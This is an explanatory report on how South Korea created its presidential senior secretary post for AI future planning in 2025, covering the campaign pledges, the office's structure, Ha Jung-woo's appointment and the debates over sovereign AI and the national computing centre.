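# The creation of South Korea's Senior Presidential Secretary for AI Future Planning in 2025

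## From campaign pledge to presidential post

The Senior Secretary for AI Future Planning (AI미래기획수석), or AI senior secretary, is the South Korean presidential aide who coordinates government policy on artificial intelligence. President Lee Jae-myung's staff announced the post on 6 June 2025, two days after he took office, and on 15 June he gave it to Ha Jung-woo, head of the AI Innovation Center at the internet company Naver. The idea came out of a short election campaign in which all the leading candidates promised to put an official in charge of AI but disagreed about what kind.

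### Aides and ministers

The chief of staff (비서실장) heads the presidential secretariat. The chief of staff for policy (정책실장) works alongside him and oversees economic and social policy, and the AI senior secretary reports to the policy chief. In June 2025 Kang Hoon-sik was chief of staff and Kim Yong-beom, a former vice minister of finance, was chief of staff for policy. Senior secretaries (수석비서관) rank below them. Each runs an office of several secretaries (비서관), who each handle one policy field. According to Asia Business Daily's *Outline of Presidential Office Economic Team Emerges Three Days After Inauguration*, Lee's reorganised office had four officials of ministerial rank, eleven of vice-ministerial rank, the level of a senior secretary, and fifty secretaries. *AI미래기획수석은 'AI 수석'만이 아니다* (정, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the AI office had secretaries for national AI policy, for scientific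 research, for population, and for climate, environment and energy.

English-language newspapers translate these titles freely. They may call a senior secretary a "chief" or a "chief officer", which can cause confusion with the chief AI officers (CAIOs), the officials responsible for AI in each ministry or agency.

The president simply appoints his aides, whereas a ministerial nominee must sit through a hearing in the National Assembly and a prime minister also needs the Assembly's consent. A minister heads a department with its own staff and budget and can issue ordinances. A senior secretary has neither a department nor the power to issue ordinances, but can advise the president, call officials together and tell them what the president wants. How readily they comply depends a good deal on how close to the president they think the aide is. The AI senior secretary, for instance, chairs a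 council of the ministries' chief AI officers, who are vice ministers, according to the government's AI action plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). These officers hold the same rank as the senior secretary, and their ministers rank one step higher.

Koreans usually call a body that coordinates policy across ministries a "control tower" (컨트롤타워). The term has no fixed legal meaning, so a candidate who promises a control tower has not yet specified who may overrule whom. Politicians use the term freely, and Lee's party also promised a new control tower for arms exports in the same campaign. In August 2026, 장 (2026), in *[종합] "李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대* applied it to three bodies at once: the presidential office, which coordinates the ministries; a presidential committee, which sets long-term strategy; and the science ministry, which carries policy out.

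"Sovereign AI" is used just as loosely. It basically means AI that a country builds and runs itself, on its own language and data, to avoid depending on foreign firms. In June 2025, BizHankook's *The Lee Jae-myung Administration's Goal of Becoming a 'Top 3 AI Powerhouse'* quoted Kang Sung-eun of the Korea International Trade Association, who wanted a sovereign AI system so that smaller manufacturers could build industrial AI on manufacturing data. A year later, Kim Yong-beom used the related phrase "AI sovereignty" for something closer to a public utility. *靑 김용범 “모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장”* (최, 2026) reports a Facebook post in which he proposed to secure it by offering AI to citizens free, with the state bearing the early risk and withdrawing once the market could sustain itself.

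### Lee's pledge

Lee inherited both the ambition and the committee from his predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, who launched a presidential National AI Committee in September 2024 to make South Korea one of the top three countries in AI (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors*, 2024). The top two countries were far ahead. Chang, in *The Lee Jae-myung Administration's Artificial Intelligence Promotion Policy*, counts forty "notable" AI models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and one from South Korea, and puts Korean private investment in AI at 1.3 billion dollars, about one-eightieth of the American figure. In February 2025 the committee conceded that Korea had far too little computing power to develop high-performance models and that Korean models trailed the best American ones by more than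 a year (국가인공지능위원회, *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안*, 2025).

Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and his removal from office led to an early election on 3 June 2025. In March, Lee suggested creating a "Korean Nvidia", a company in which private investors would hold 70 percent and the public the rest. Lee, who had recently stepped down as leader of the Democratic Party, held his first official campaign event on 14 April at FuriosaAI, a Korean startup that designs AI chips. There, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI takes center stage as candidates unveil plans* (2025) reported, he promised "an era of 100 trillion won" in AI investment. He also pledged at least 50,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run large AI models, and a Korean counterpart to ChatGPT that every citizen could use for free.

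At the exchange rate of the time, 100 trillion won was about 70 billion dollars. *What Lee pledged to do as president* (Choi, 2025) gives 73 billion. Several English-language pages list 735 billion, which is ten times too much.

It is harder to establish whether Lee meant public or private money. In a Facebook post before the FuriosaAI visit, summarised in TechBriefly's *Lee pledges ₩100 trillion AI investment for South Korea* (2025), he described the state as a catalyst for private investment and promised to raise the AI budget above the level of developed countries. In its formal list of ten pledges, the Democratic Party (더불어민주당) treated public spending and private investment separately. It promised to raise AI's share of the budget to at least the level of advanced countries and to open an era of 100 trillion won in private investment (민간 투자 100조원 시대). But the party's brochure for voters,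 *제21대 대통령선거 책자형 선거공보* (2025), describes the 100 trillion won as "government + private" (정부+민간).

The government's AI budget for 2025 was 3.6 trillion won, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, even after a supplementary budget had doubled it. Spread over a five-year term, 100 trillion won comes to 20 trillion a year, more than five times as much. The brochure's wording left unclear whether Lee was announcing an enormous spending programme, with the state paying most of it, or forecasting what companies would invest.

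Neither of these documents mentions a new presidential aide. That promise appeared in the longer policy booklet, which came out around the start of early voting on 29 May. According to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae Myung Shifts Focus from "Basic" Series to AI* (2025), Lee proposed in the booklet to strengthen the National AI Committee as the control tower for AI, create a senior secretary for AI policy (AI정책수석) in the presidential office and appoint a chief AI officer. Under the party's plan, then, the committee would lead on AI and the aide would supplement it. The booklet also replaced "basic income" and related policies, the signature of Lee's 2022 campaign, with growth through AI, and dropped his 2022 proposal for a deputy prime minister for science and technology.

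### What the rivals offered

Kim Moon-soo, the candidate of the conservative People Power Party, took up the idea that Lee had dropped. In his party's platform (국민의힘, 2025), he promised a deputy prime minister for science and technology with control over research budgets and organisation, a 100 trillion won fund drawing on public, private and foreign corporate money, and training for 200,000 young AI specialists. He also proposed six large nuclear reactors to supply the AI industry with electricity. His plans for coordinating the ministries were close to Lee's. He wanted a stronger National AI Committee to settle differences between ministries and assess the effects of new AI regulation. Like Lee, he also wanted a dedicated AI adviser in government, which he called an AI policy aide (AI 정책보좌관), though his party did not say where in government the aide would work.

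Han Duck-soo, a former prime minister running as an independent, went much further. On 7 May his team proposed an AI Innovation Strategy Ministry whose head would rank as deputy prime minister. According to Asia Business Daily's *Han Ducksoo Announces First Pledge*, the ministry would absorb the government's work on AI, science, industry, research, training and science diplomacy. The finance ministry would set only a spending ceiling, and the new ministry would decide the detailed budget within it. Han also wanted 500,000 advanced AI chips by 2030, ten times Lee's minimum. His spokesman, Yoon Ki-chan, blamed "turf wars between ministries" for the state of AI policy and for excessive regulation. Han left the race within days, when the People Power Party kept Kim as its candidate.

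Lee Jun-seok of the small Reform Party left AI out of his ten main pledges but told interviewers that he would appoint a deputy prime minister for AI strategy, to make policy more consistent and ensure that ministries carried it out. He named no sum for AI funding. BizHankook's *100 Trillion Won Support* reported that he thought talk of 100 or 200 trillion won showed a poor understanding of the industry, which he believed needed private investment and regulatory reform. The 200 trillion figure was aimed at Han Dong-hoon, who had offered that much in the People Power Party's primary.

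These proposals all responded to the complaint that several ministries made AI policy and nobody could make them agree. BizHankook noted criticism that the existing committee lacked the authority to cover the whole government. The proposals differed mainly in how much formal power they would have moved. Han would have given one minister the money and the staff. Kim and Lee Jun-seok each wanted a deputy prime minister, who would at least have outranked other ministers. Lee Jae-myung's plan was the easiest to set up but the weakest on paper. His senior secretary would have had neither those resources nor that rank, and would have had to rely on the president's backing and the committee.

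### The missing "how"

Commentators at the time paid little attention to these differences and objected mainly to the figures. Asia Business Daily's *[Policy Analysis] 'AI Pledges' Presented as a National Solution... Missing the 'How'*, from 21 May, collected several of the complaints. Choi Kyung-jin, head of the Korea Artificial Intelligence Law Society, saw little difference between the candidates. An unnamed industry insider said that even the government's earlier target of 18,000 GPUs was hard to reach and that nobody had explained where 50,000 would come from. Lee Seong-yeop, a professor at Korea University, criticized the lack of any mention of recruiting AI talent from abroad. This last criticism was too sweeping, since Kim's platform from a week earlier had offered matched public and private money for that purpose.

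The doubts about funding were better founded. Experts told Korea JoongAng Daily that without workable sources of money, a government would struggle to spend even half of 100 trillion won within one presidential term. Moon Jeong-hoon of Yonsei University argued that private and even foreign funds would have to supply much of it. BizHankook reported that when journalists asked where the money would come from, Lee's side pointed to larger public spending and to the previous government's plan to attract 65 trillion won of private investment. If that plan counted towards the total, close to two-thirds of Lee's 100 trillion won was investment that the previous government had already planned to attract.

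Others asked what the money was for. Kim Dong-hwan, chief executive of the AI startup 42Maru, asked whether the candidates meant to build large models around the conglomerates, back startups that would sell AI applications abroad, or buy into companies such as OpenAI. Hong In-gi of Kyung Hee University warned that a state-led Korean ChatGPT might slow private innovation, as he thought state-led telecommunications projects had done. Kim Seung-joo of Korea University found Lee's plans for chips, software and training fairly concrete but saw no data policy, and he asked why earlier governments' attempts to open up public data had failed.

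Jeon Sung-min, a professor at Gachon University, was more forgiving. He told BizHankook that a candidate can hardly set funding and investment targets at the pledge stage, and that choosing which layer of the industry to support mattered more. He would have started with infrastructure and cloud computing, which companies cannot easily pay for alone. This seems a fair defence of a campaign document. Leaving the targets open also meant that the winner would have to make most of the real choices after the vote, and would need somebody to prepare them.

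### A government without a transition

Lee won with 49.42 percent of the vote, against 41.15 for Kim and 8.34 for Lee Jun-seok. After an ordinary election, a South Korean president-elect has some weeks for a transition committee to set priorities and reorganize the government. After a vacancy, there is no transition period because the new president's term begins as soon as the election authorities confirm the result, which for Lee was on 4 June. A year later, in *Opening Remarks by President Lee Jae Myung at the Press Conference* (Lee, 2026), he recalled that his government had set sail "without even a moment to catch its breath".

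Moon Jae-in, the last president to start this way, named his chief of staff on his first day in 2017. Reorganising the ministries took longer because it required an amendment to the Government Organization Act, which did not take effect until eleven weeks after his inauguration. He did not have a full cabinet until his 97th day. Lee's party had a majority in the Assembly, so he could expect to move faster, but a new ministry or a new deputy prime minister would still have required legislation. To create a new senior secretary, he only had to revise the regulations of the presidential office.

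On 5 June Lee chose the chair of a National Policy Planning Committee, which was to stand in for the missing transition team and work out the government's main tasks. His staff announced the AI post the next day, before the committee had begun work.

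## What the presidential office created and how it justified it

### The 6 June briefing

Kang Hoon-sik, the chief of staff, announced the AI post as part of a general reorganisation of the presidential office. He told reporters that Lee wanted a "fast and practical" organisation built on responsibility, competence and a focus on the future, according to Asia Economy's *National Situation Room Expanded as Control Tower*.

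Much of the plan concerned general government operations. Lee's staff enlarged the National Situation Room, merged two secretaries' offices with overlapping duties, and put the National Crisis Management Center directly under the head of the National Security Office. A new fiscal planning adviser would work out how to pay for the government's main tasks. The senior secretary for civil society became the senior secretary for "listening and integration". This secretary would mediate social conflicts and have a youth officer to gather young people's opinions.

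Lee also restored two secretary posts that Yoon had abolished, one for national records and one for gender equality and the family. He added a secretary for judicial reform and another for oceans and fisheries, who would handle the oceans ministry's move to Busan. A temporary secretary would organise the president's return to the Blue House, the compound Yoon had left in 2022.

Kang said the new AI office would work on making South Korea one of the top three AI powers, on growth strategies and on "future challenges". It would also deal with advanced technology, population and the climate crisis. Bizhankook's *President Lee Jae-myung Appoints Policy Chief Kim Yong-beom and Senior Secretaries* gives almost the same list and adds the promotion of the AI industry.

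This was a list of goals, with little argument for the post itself. Neither outlet reports Kang explaining why AI needed an aide of this rank, what the aide could require of ministries, or how the aide and the presidential committee on AI would divide the work. Both outlets use the phrase "control tower" to describe the enlarged situation room, not the AI post.

The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *韓国李政権の科学技術政策* (2026), a survey of Lee's science policy based on Korean government documents, gives a fuller rationale. According to the survey, Yoon's committee mainly gave advice and was weak at coordinating ministries. Lee's government therefore made the committee responsible for coordinating all AI policy and created the senior secretary as part of the same presidentially led system. This criticism of Yoon's committee matches the complaint behind all the candidates' proposals, but it justifies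 strengthening the committee more directly than adding another aide.

Neither account of the briefing mentions AI safety or regulation. Kang referred to the "safety of the people" only to explain the transfer of the crisis centre. The government's five-year plan, published in August 2025, did promise work on AI ethics, safety and trust, including technology to prevent misuse, and made the science ministry responsible. According to the Japan Science and Technology Agency, the committee's tasks include reviewing AI regulation and preparing the rules under the AI Basic Act, South Korea's general AI law. The senior secretary could still take part in this work, but Kang presented the post as a way to promote growth, and other bodies received the explicit duties on safety.

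### From AI policy to future planning

Lee had promised an aide for AI policy in his campaign booklet, but Kang announced one for AI future planning, with a much larger remit. The Korean title can mean either planning for a future shaped by AI or AI together with planning for the future. Bizhankook's machine translation, "AI and Future Planning", uses the second meaning, and the mandate supports that reading. *South Korean president Lee Jae-myung names deputy national security, AI advisers* (Son, 2025) listed the holder's fields as nationwide AI adoption, science and technology, population planning and climate change.

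These fields all involve long-term problems, which is roughly what Kang meant by future challenges. AI and energy are also connected in practice, because AI data centres and chip factories need a great deal of electricity. According to the Japan Science and Technology Agency, this demand helped push Lee's government away from an early exit from nuclear power and towards small modular reactors and new nuclear plants. An aide who oversees both AI and energy can at least anticipate that conflict. Population policy is less closely related, and neither outlet reports Kang arguing for a link.

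The obvious risk is that AI crowds out the office's other responsibilities. 정 wrote that by August 2026 people had come to see the whole office as existing for AI. He argued that research policy needs a ten-year view, and feared that a government with a single five-year term would prefer achievements it could show before the term ended. His column is an opinion piece, not a study of the office's work, but the concern follows from the office's design. Lee set a ranking as the target for AI, while Kang announced nothing so definite for population or climate.

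### Inside the office

The Korea Times' *Lee appoints veteran economic bureaucrat as presidential policy chief* (2025) reported that Kim Yong-beom, the policy chief to whom the senior secretary reports, had become a civil servant in 1987 and made his career in financial regulation and at the finance ministry. Kang recommended him for his grasp of overall economic policy. The AI aide therefore reported to the president through an economic official. This could help the aide when he needed money from the finance ministry, but it also made AI one of many subjects the policy chief handled.

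성 (2026), in *靑 수석 37.5% 물갈이…정책라인은 유지, 개각 본격화 신호탄*, counted eight senior secretaries on the presidential office's organisation chart in June 2026, covering political affairs, public communication, listening and integration, civil affairs, personnel, economic growth, social affairs and AI future planning. The National Security Office was separate. Its third deputy director, whom Lee appointed on the same day as Ha Jung-woo, oversaw economic security and cybersecurity, so some AI-related issues, such as attacks on computer networks, went first to that office.

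Four secretaries work under the AI senior secretary:

- The secretary for national AI policy is the only one of the four with AI in the title. Kim Woo-chang held this job until he returned to academia in November 2026, according to 문 (2026), in *靑, 신임 '국가AI정책비서관'에 이지수 전 삼성전자 상무 임명*.
- The secretary for science and technology research covers research policy and, on the Japanese agency's chart, doubles as the officer for biotechnology.
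- The secretary for population policy works on the low birth rate and the ageing of the population.
- The secretary for climate, environment and energy has a field that largely matches that of the Ministry of Climate, Energy and Environment, which Lee's government formed by moving energy policy from the industry ministry to the environment ministry.

The senior secretary also sits on a council that settles disputes between ministries over science and AI. Most of its many members are ministers whose work involves science and technology. The science minister chairs it as deputy prime minister, a title that Lee's government revived after 17 years, although Lee had left it out of his 2025 platform.

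A presidential decree on the organisation of the secretariat (대통령비서실 직제) governs this structure, rather than an act of the National Assembly. Article 14 of the Government Organization Act, published in English by the Korea Legislation Research Institute, provides for the Office of the President but does not create individual senior secretaries or divide the work among them. The cabinet deliberates on such a decree and the president issues it. Asia Economy noted that the changes Kang announced on 6 June still required decree amendments, so they were only a plan at that point.

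Such a decree cannot expand an aide's limited formal powers. It also gives the post little protection, because a later president can rename, merge or abolish the post by another decree. Kang's briefing and the organisation chart publicly define the job, but neither covers what happens when a ministry refuses to cooperate.

### The choice of Ha Jung-woo

On 6 June Kang announced the policy chief, the fiscal planning adviser and the senior secretaries for economic growth and social affairs, but no one yet for the AI post. According to Bizhankook, Lee chose this first group for their expertise and their ability to start work at once. Nine days later Lee appointed someone from industry to the AI post.

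Ha Jung-woo had three degrees in computer science from Seoul National University and had spent nine years as a leading researcher at Naver. He had led the development of the company's Korean large language model, the kind of system that underlies ChatGPT. According to Asia Economy's *Kim Hyunjong Appointed First Deputy Director of National Security Office*, Kang justified the choice by calling Ha an AI expert who had argued for a "virtuous cycle", in which the state supports businesses and businesses share what they achieve.

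Ha had described in recent lectures how such a cycle would work. The state would secure AI accelerators, mostly GPUs, and provide them to Korean AI companies. The companies would build Korean language models and release them as open source. Smaller firms could then build products on them without paying to train their own large models.

One objection was that the chips would end up with a few large companies. In Bizhankook's *Naver Cloud Center Head Ha Jung-woo Appointed as Senior Presidential Secretary*, Ha answered that the state could guarantee fair distribution and transparent use if it owned the chips. Ownership does give the state that power, but someone still has to choose the recipients and decide how much they must release in return. A company that releases a weak model and keeps its best one may not have shared enough to justify its use of public chips. Kang's summary did not specify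 these terms, which were especially important because Naver, Ha's employer until then, was an obvious candidate for support.

The plan closely matched Lee's campaign pledges on GPUs and a free Korean chatbot. It also rested on Ha's long-standing case for sovereign AI, which he defined in more cultural terms than many others did. He wanted systems that understood a country's language, institutions and values. As one example of what goes wrong without them, Bizhankook cites foreign models that call the waters between Korea and Japan the "Sea of Japan" instead of the "East Sea", the Korean name. Ha even described sovereign AI as a possible answer to the "neo-imperialism of the digital age".

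He was more pragmatic about technology. He thought Korea did not have to invent everything itself and would do better to catch up quickly with existing methods and turn them into useful services. For him, sovereignty depended mainly on who built and controlled the models. Korea would still depend on foreign chips, since the leading GPUs came from American companies. The government also planned to develop Korean AI chips, known as neural processing units, but those would take time.

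Ha did not think Korea could manage alone, either. On 8 June, after the position was announced and a week before he was appointed to it, he wrote on Facebook that Korea should lead "a coalition of middle-power countries concerned about technological dependence". He suggested that Lee raise the idea at the G7 summit that month and follow it with a plan of action at the October meeting of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum (The Korea Times, 2025). Such a coalition would also have had commercial uses, since Naver was already selling sovereign AI abroad, beginning with Saudi Arabia and the Philippines.

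Lee left for the G7 summit in Canada the day after the appointment. Neither Ha nor the security officials appointed alongside him travelled with Lee, Son reported. When APEC leaders met in Gyeongju later that year, they adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030, under which South Korea would set up and pay for an Asia-Pacific AI centre. That gave Korea a leading part in regional cooperation, but APEC includes both the United States and China, so it was not the kind of coalition Ha had proposed.

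### How far it was a first

The Korea Times called Ha the government's first senior presidential secretary for AI and said no earlier senior secretary had a mandate to handle the country's investments and policies for AI infrastructure. Ha was the first to hold that title, but the claim about the mandate needs more care because presidents had been adding and removing technology aides in their offices for more than a decade.

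Park Geun-hye, president from 2013 to 2017, had a senior secretary for future strategy (미래전략수석) who covered science, technology and information and communications, so the "future" in the new post's name also had a precedent. Her successor, Moon Jae-in, downgraded the position, according to Daum News' *Presidential office to revive senior science secretary post*. Moon kept an adviser for science and technology (과학기술보좌관), equal in rank to a senior secretary, throughout his term, and three people held that job in turn. The word "scrapped", which the article also uses, therefore overstates the loss.

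In January 2020 Moon added a secretary for digital innovation, one rank below senior secretary. Ryu's *Blue House Organizational Restructuring* reported the change as part of a reshuffle at the start of the second half of Moon's term, which left the office with 12 senior secretaries and 49 secretaries. The new post's title covered digital policy in general and did not mention AI.

At first, Yoon's secretary for science and technology worked under the senior secretary for economic affairs. In November 2023, his office planned to restore a senior secretary for science, even as it defended a 16.6 percent cut to the government's 2024 research budget.

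The restored office, which opened in 2024, is the closest precedent for Ha's. Park Sang-wook, a professor at Seoul National University, led it, with four secretaries for research and development, AI and digital affairs, advanced biotechnology, and future and strategic technology. Asia Economy's *Yoon Appoints Lee Kyung-woo as AI and Digital Secretary* describes Lee as a Yonsei University computer scientist who specialised in machine learning and the internet of things and had earlier spent six years at LG Electronics. Yoon thus had a technical expert with industry experience advising him on AI, with AI in the adviser's title, more than a year before Ha's appointment. Park's portfolio also included AI, and Yoon's government had already planned public investment in computing.

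The two offices differed less in their resources for AI than their titles suggest. Each had four secretaries, only one of whom had AI in their title. The larger change was in the other three posts, which Yoon had assigned to research, biotechnology and strategic technology. Lee gave research and biotechnology to a single secretary and used the other two posts for population and for climate and energy.

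AI's place at the top of the office was new. Under Yoon, the aide with AI in their title was a secretary who worked for a senior secretary for science and technology. Lee raised the post to senior secretary, put science policy under it and appointed someone who had built large language models.

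## What the Korean press and scientists said in 2025

Commentators in the summer of 2025 argued about the programme the president's new AI aide was to carry out and about the people Lee had chosen to run it, but few objected to the post itself. Some also feared that the government's enthusiasm for AI would harm other sciences.

### A welcome, and a data centre without a builder

The Chosun Ilbo, a conservative daily not naturally aligned with Lee's party, welcomed the appointment. In the editorial *S. Korea finally takes first step toward AI data center* (2025), published three days after Lee chose Ha, the paper wrote that picking a private-sector expert in his forties "offers new hope". It also backed sovereign AI, arguing that it would let Korean firms build their own services without foreign control.

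The paper complained that deadlock in the National Assembly over the AI Basic Act had wasted more than four years, although the law passed only about two years after ChatGPT launched. It saw little Korean presence in the global AI industry apart from memory chips. It therefore called for the immediate creation of a national AI data centre where Korean developers could build a model and release it as open source.

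In Ahn Sung-mi's *President Lee turns to technocrats as South Korea pushes for AI leadership* (2025), two academics defended the hiring of industry experts. Hwang Yong-sik, who teaches business at Sejong University, thought the state could lead but could not develop AI without companies. Lee had just nominated Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG AI Research, to lead the science ministry, and Choi Byung-ho of Korea University said of that post, "We can't afford to put a generalist or bureaucrat in that role." The argument applies only partly to Ha. Knowing how to train a large model helps an aide judge what companies ask for, but much of a senior secretary's work is getting ministries to agree, and career officials have more practice at that.

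The previous government had already failed twice to find a builder for the data centre that the Chosun Ilbo wanted immediately. Under an acting president, it had announced the 2.5 trillion won National AI Computing Center in January 2025. The science ministry planned to set up a 51 percent state-owned company with private investors. The company would build the centre outside the Seoul area and offer computing power to startups, smaller firms and universities. Naver, the messaging company Kakao and the country's three mobile carriers came to the briefing, but nobody applied, as Asia Business Daily's *First Public Call for AI Computing Center Draws Zero Applications* reported on 30 May. The ministry repeated the call on 2 June with the same terms and again received no bids.

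The Chosun Ilbo blamed the division of power and risk. The state would hold the majority and make the decisions, while the companies would be fully responsible for running the centre and making it profitable. BizHankook reported in *The Decisive Reason Why No One Bid on the '2.5 Trillion Won'* that each side would contribute up to 200 billion won over six years and the company would have to borrow the rest. The article also described a buyback clause that obliged the private partners to purchase the state's shares if the government demanded it, possibly for well above their market value. A company could invest heavily in a centre it did not control and then owe the state money if the venture failed.

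The ministry also wanted Korean-made neural processing units (NPUs) to make up as much as half of the centre's AI chips by 2030, but demand for them was weak. Asia Business Daily's *100 Trillion Won for AI Investment?* cites a survey by a state-affiliated institute in which seven in ten Korean AI companies had no plans to adopt NPUs. Baek Eun-kyung, a professor at Ewha Womans University, doubted that better terms would be enough, because Korea had too few specialists in the systems such a centre needs.

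By August the delays were worrying the industry. Yoo (2025) pointed out in *What South Korea stands to lose from AI project delays* that the reform of the presidential AI committee and the detailed rules for the AI Basic Act had also stalled. On 8 September the ministry opened a third call for bids. It cut the public stake, removed the buyback clause and dropped the quota for Korean chips, according to Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%*. Two state banks would invest as preferred shareholders, and companies could claim larger tax credits.

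Later events supported the Chosun Ilbo's diagnosis more than its demand for speed. The ministry changed the terms the paper had criticised, but rewriting them took most of the summer. A consortium led by Samsung SDS signed up as operator in 2026. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium Finalized as Operator for National AI Computing Center Project* lists Naver Cloud and Kakao among the consortium's members.

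### Support, but where was the plan?

Asia Business Daily published a more guarded column on 11 June, after Kang had announced the post but before Lee had filled it. *Expectations and Concerns for the "AI Chief"* recalled that Yoon's government had spent much of its time dealing with anger over research cuts, and that its senior secretary for science "quietly disappeared from history". An unnamed representative of the AI industry was glad that the government took AI seriously but said a new office would not immediately solve the industry's problems.

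The precedent is a fair reason for caution, but it has more to do with the presidents such offices serve than with how the offices are designed. No change in office structure would have prevented the quarrel over Yoon's research budget.

The columnist wanted the state to invest boldly, support startups, train specialists, and help AI companies work with other industries. Lee had named a sum and a ranking, but the columnist wrote that "a concrete blueprint has yet to be revealed". The column did not discuss what the new office should be able to require of ministries, the question that had divided the candidates in the spring.

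Much of the missing blueprint concerned money. In late June, BizHankook's *Naver and Kakao "Smile" at Government AI Policy* reported that the science ministry planned to spend 12.3 trillion won over five years to make South Korea a top-three AI power, about one-eighth of the 100 trillion won Lee had promised. In August, Lee presented a five-year agenda that included AI and would cost 210 trillion won. The Korea Times, in *Gov't AI initiative faces financing questions* (2025), was still asking how he would pay for it.

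### Should the state build AI at all?

Lee Duck-hwan, an emeritus professor of chemistry and science communication at Sogang University, made the broadest case against the programme. In a 30 June article in Asia Business Daily, *The Balance Between Artificial Intelligence and Basic Science Is Crucial*, he listed slogans that earlier governments had pressed on scientists, such as "green growth" and the "creative economy". He also recalled the AI textbooks that the education ministry had promoted as a world first, which he considered a reckless mistake.

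He saw AI as a creative field in which nobody yet knew what would work, so he thought a state that tried to direct it would probably get in the way. He therefore saw no reason for the government to build data centres or develop sovereign AI, and he rejected the idea that it should pay for citizens to use chatbots. He thought it should instead remove unnecessary regulation and guarantee enough electricity, which he believed solar and wind power could not do. He was cautious partly because generative AI was, by his count, only two years old, but his objection to state direction does not depend on the technology's age.

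President Lee had answered a simpler version of this objection ten days earlier, at a meeting with business leaders in Ulsan. Financial News' *Is it like saying we shouldn't farm because Vietnam has rice?* (2025) reported that he compared people who thought ChatGPT made a Korean model unnecessary to people who would give up Korean farming because Vietnam has plenty of rice. He was worried about dependence on foreign suppliers. But South Korea protects its rice farmers at considerable expense, so the comparison also suggests that Korean AI might need costly support. It also doesn't address the argument of the chemist, who had no objection to Korean AI if private companies developed it.

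The president had come to Ulsan for the launch of a large AI data centre. According to *South Korea to pour $735 bn into developing sovereign AI* (2025), a Chosun Ilbo report, SK Group and Amazon Web Services had announced they would invest several trillion won in a centre there. Lee Duck-hwan could have used it as an example, because private investors were building in Ulsan while the state could not find a partner for its own project. But the state's centre was supposed to serve universities and small firms, which were less attractive customers.

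Supporters and opponents also drew different lessons from DeepSeek, the Chinese startup that reported training a strong model for about $6 million. In The Diplomat's *South Korea's Sovereign AI Gambit* (2025), Rajiv Kumar and Yihwan Cho write that Korean officials concluded from the model that a country without America's capital could compete, though experts dispute the reported cost. Lee Duck-hwan considered DeepSeek a cheaper imitation of American work and of little significance. Ha wanted Korea to catch up quickly using existing methods, so a cheap and competent imitation was close to his goal.

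Many startup founders objected on more practical grounds, thinking that Korea had already lost the race to build the largest general models and should put its money into applications for medicine, law or finance. Kumar and Cho report that these founders did not see OpenAI or Anthropic as threats, since they could build products on the American companies' models at low cost. One chief executive predicted that foreign AI companies and Korean software firms would end up competing together against "the government's AI". Hwang Ri-geon, a co-founder of the recruitment platform WantedLab, had likewise told Asia Business Daily on Lee's first day in office that useful services were a more realistic aim than competing over language models.

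The government answered that a national model would be a public good, an "AI highway" open to every startup. The comparison works only if the model is good enough for startups to prefer it, or cheap enough to make up for being worse. Kumar and Cho found that the market remained unconvinced.

*WiBro, Public Certificate, Bada OS*, published in Asia Business Daily on 28 June, took a middle position. It said Korea plainly needed sovereign AI and asked how to avoid repeating past failures. WiBro, a Korean wireless internet technology, became an international standard but attracted too few foreign partners and closed in 2018, after a rival technology overtook it. The "public certificate" was a digital signature that Korean law required for many online purchases until 2020. The requirement kept better products out of the market and forced users to install one security program after another.

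The column also cited successes, such as KakaoTalk and Naver's search engine, which had held off much larger foreign rivals. It concluded that the government should let users choose foreign AI, keep several Korean developers in competition and make sure their systems worked with those used abroad. However, its evidence that planners had learned these lessons consisted mainly of statements from Naver, which had an obvious interest in sounding reassuring.

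### Basic science

Lee Duck-hwan also complained that AI would crowd out other research. He warned of an "AI tsunami" and asked the government to restore small grants for neglected fields, regional universities and young researchers, which had suffered under Yoon. He wanted specialists in basic science alongside the AI experts, because he did not think it enough for the AI experts to say that they, too, were scientists and understood the value of basic research. He also wanted officials to listen to the mathematical, physical and chemical societies, and thought that making the science minister a deputy prime minister would not be sufficient.

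Oh Se-jung, a physicist and former president of Seoul National University, reported the same worry in the JoongAng Ilbo on 25 July. In *New science minister faces urgent tasks in AI, research and talent retention* (Oh, 2025), he noted that the science minister and the presidential aide both came from the AI field, and that some scientists worried about other fields. He still thought AI was important enough to justify "a temporary policy focus".

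Oh was cautious about the government's target and thought even third place would be difficult. One 2024 index gave the United States 100 points, China 53.9 and South Korea 27.3, which put Korea sixth. He recommended concentrating on "physical AI", which combines software with machines and would draw on Korea's strength in manufacturing. He also hoped a minister from industry might improve a public research system that punished failure and therefore favoured safe projects.

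Both scientists wanted the government to repair basic research, and both blamed its troubles on Yoon's cuts rather than on AI. Oh wrote that the cuts had led some graduate students to change careers. He was reassured by the new minister's promise to restore the lost programmes, but noted that the finance ministry would have a say in the funding. Lee Duck-hwan wanted more than a promise. Oh's argument is weaker on this point because he did not say how long "temporary" might last or how anyone would know it had ended.

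### Naver's people and the public's chips

The fear that public chips would go to a few companies had a basis in Ha's own proposals. The Chosun Ilbo reported that he had earlier urged the government to choose three or four "national AI champions" and equip them with at least 5,000 GPUs. If he meant 5,000 each, four champions would take at least 20,000 of the 50,000 that Lee had promised. Ha's answer was for the state to own the chips and for the models to be released as open source.

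Companies that ran specialised websites for used cars, travel or shopping also worried about losing customers to Naver and Kakao. An official at one of them told BizHankook that the two firms already knew a great deal about consumers from their searches, and could use that knowledge to do this if the state supported their AI. The official wanted the government to make open source compulsory in its AI investment plans, which would have made Ha's promise enforceable. Naver and Kakao would still have kept some of their advantage, because a company can release a model and keep its customers' data.

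Investors expected the large platforms to gain. Naver's shares rose by as much as 58 percent after Lee took office, and JP Morgan raised its target price because it expected the company to benefit from sovereign AI. Investors' optimism about Naver is poor evidence that Ha would favour the company, his former employer, because Kakao's shares nearly doubled between 20 May and 24 June, and Ha did not come from Kakao.

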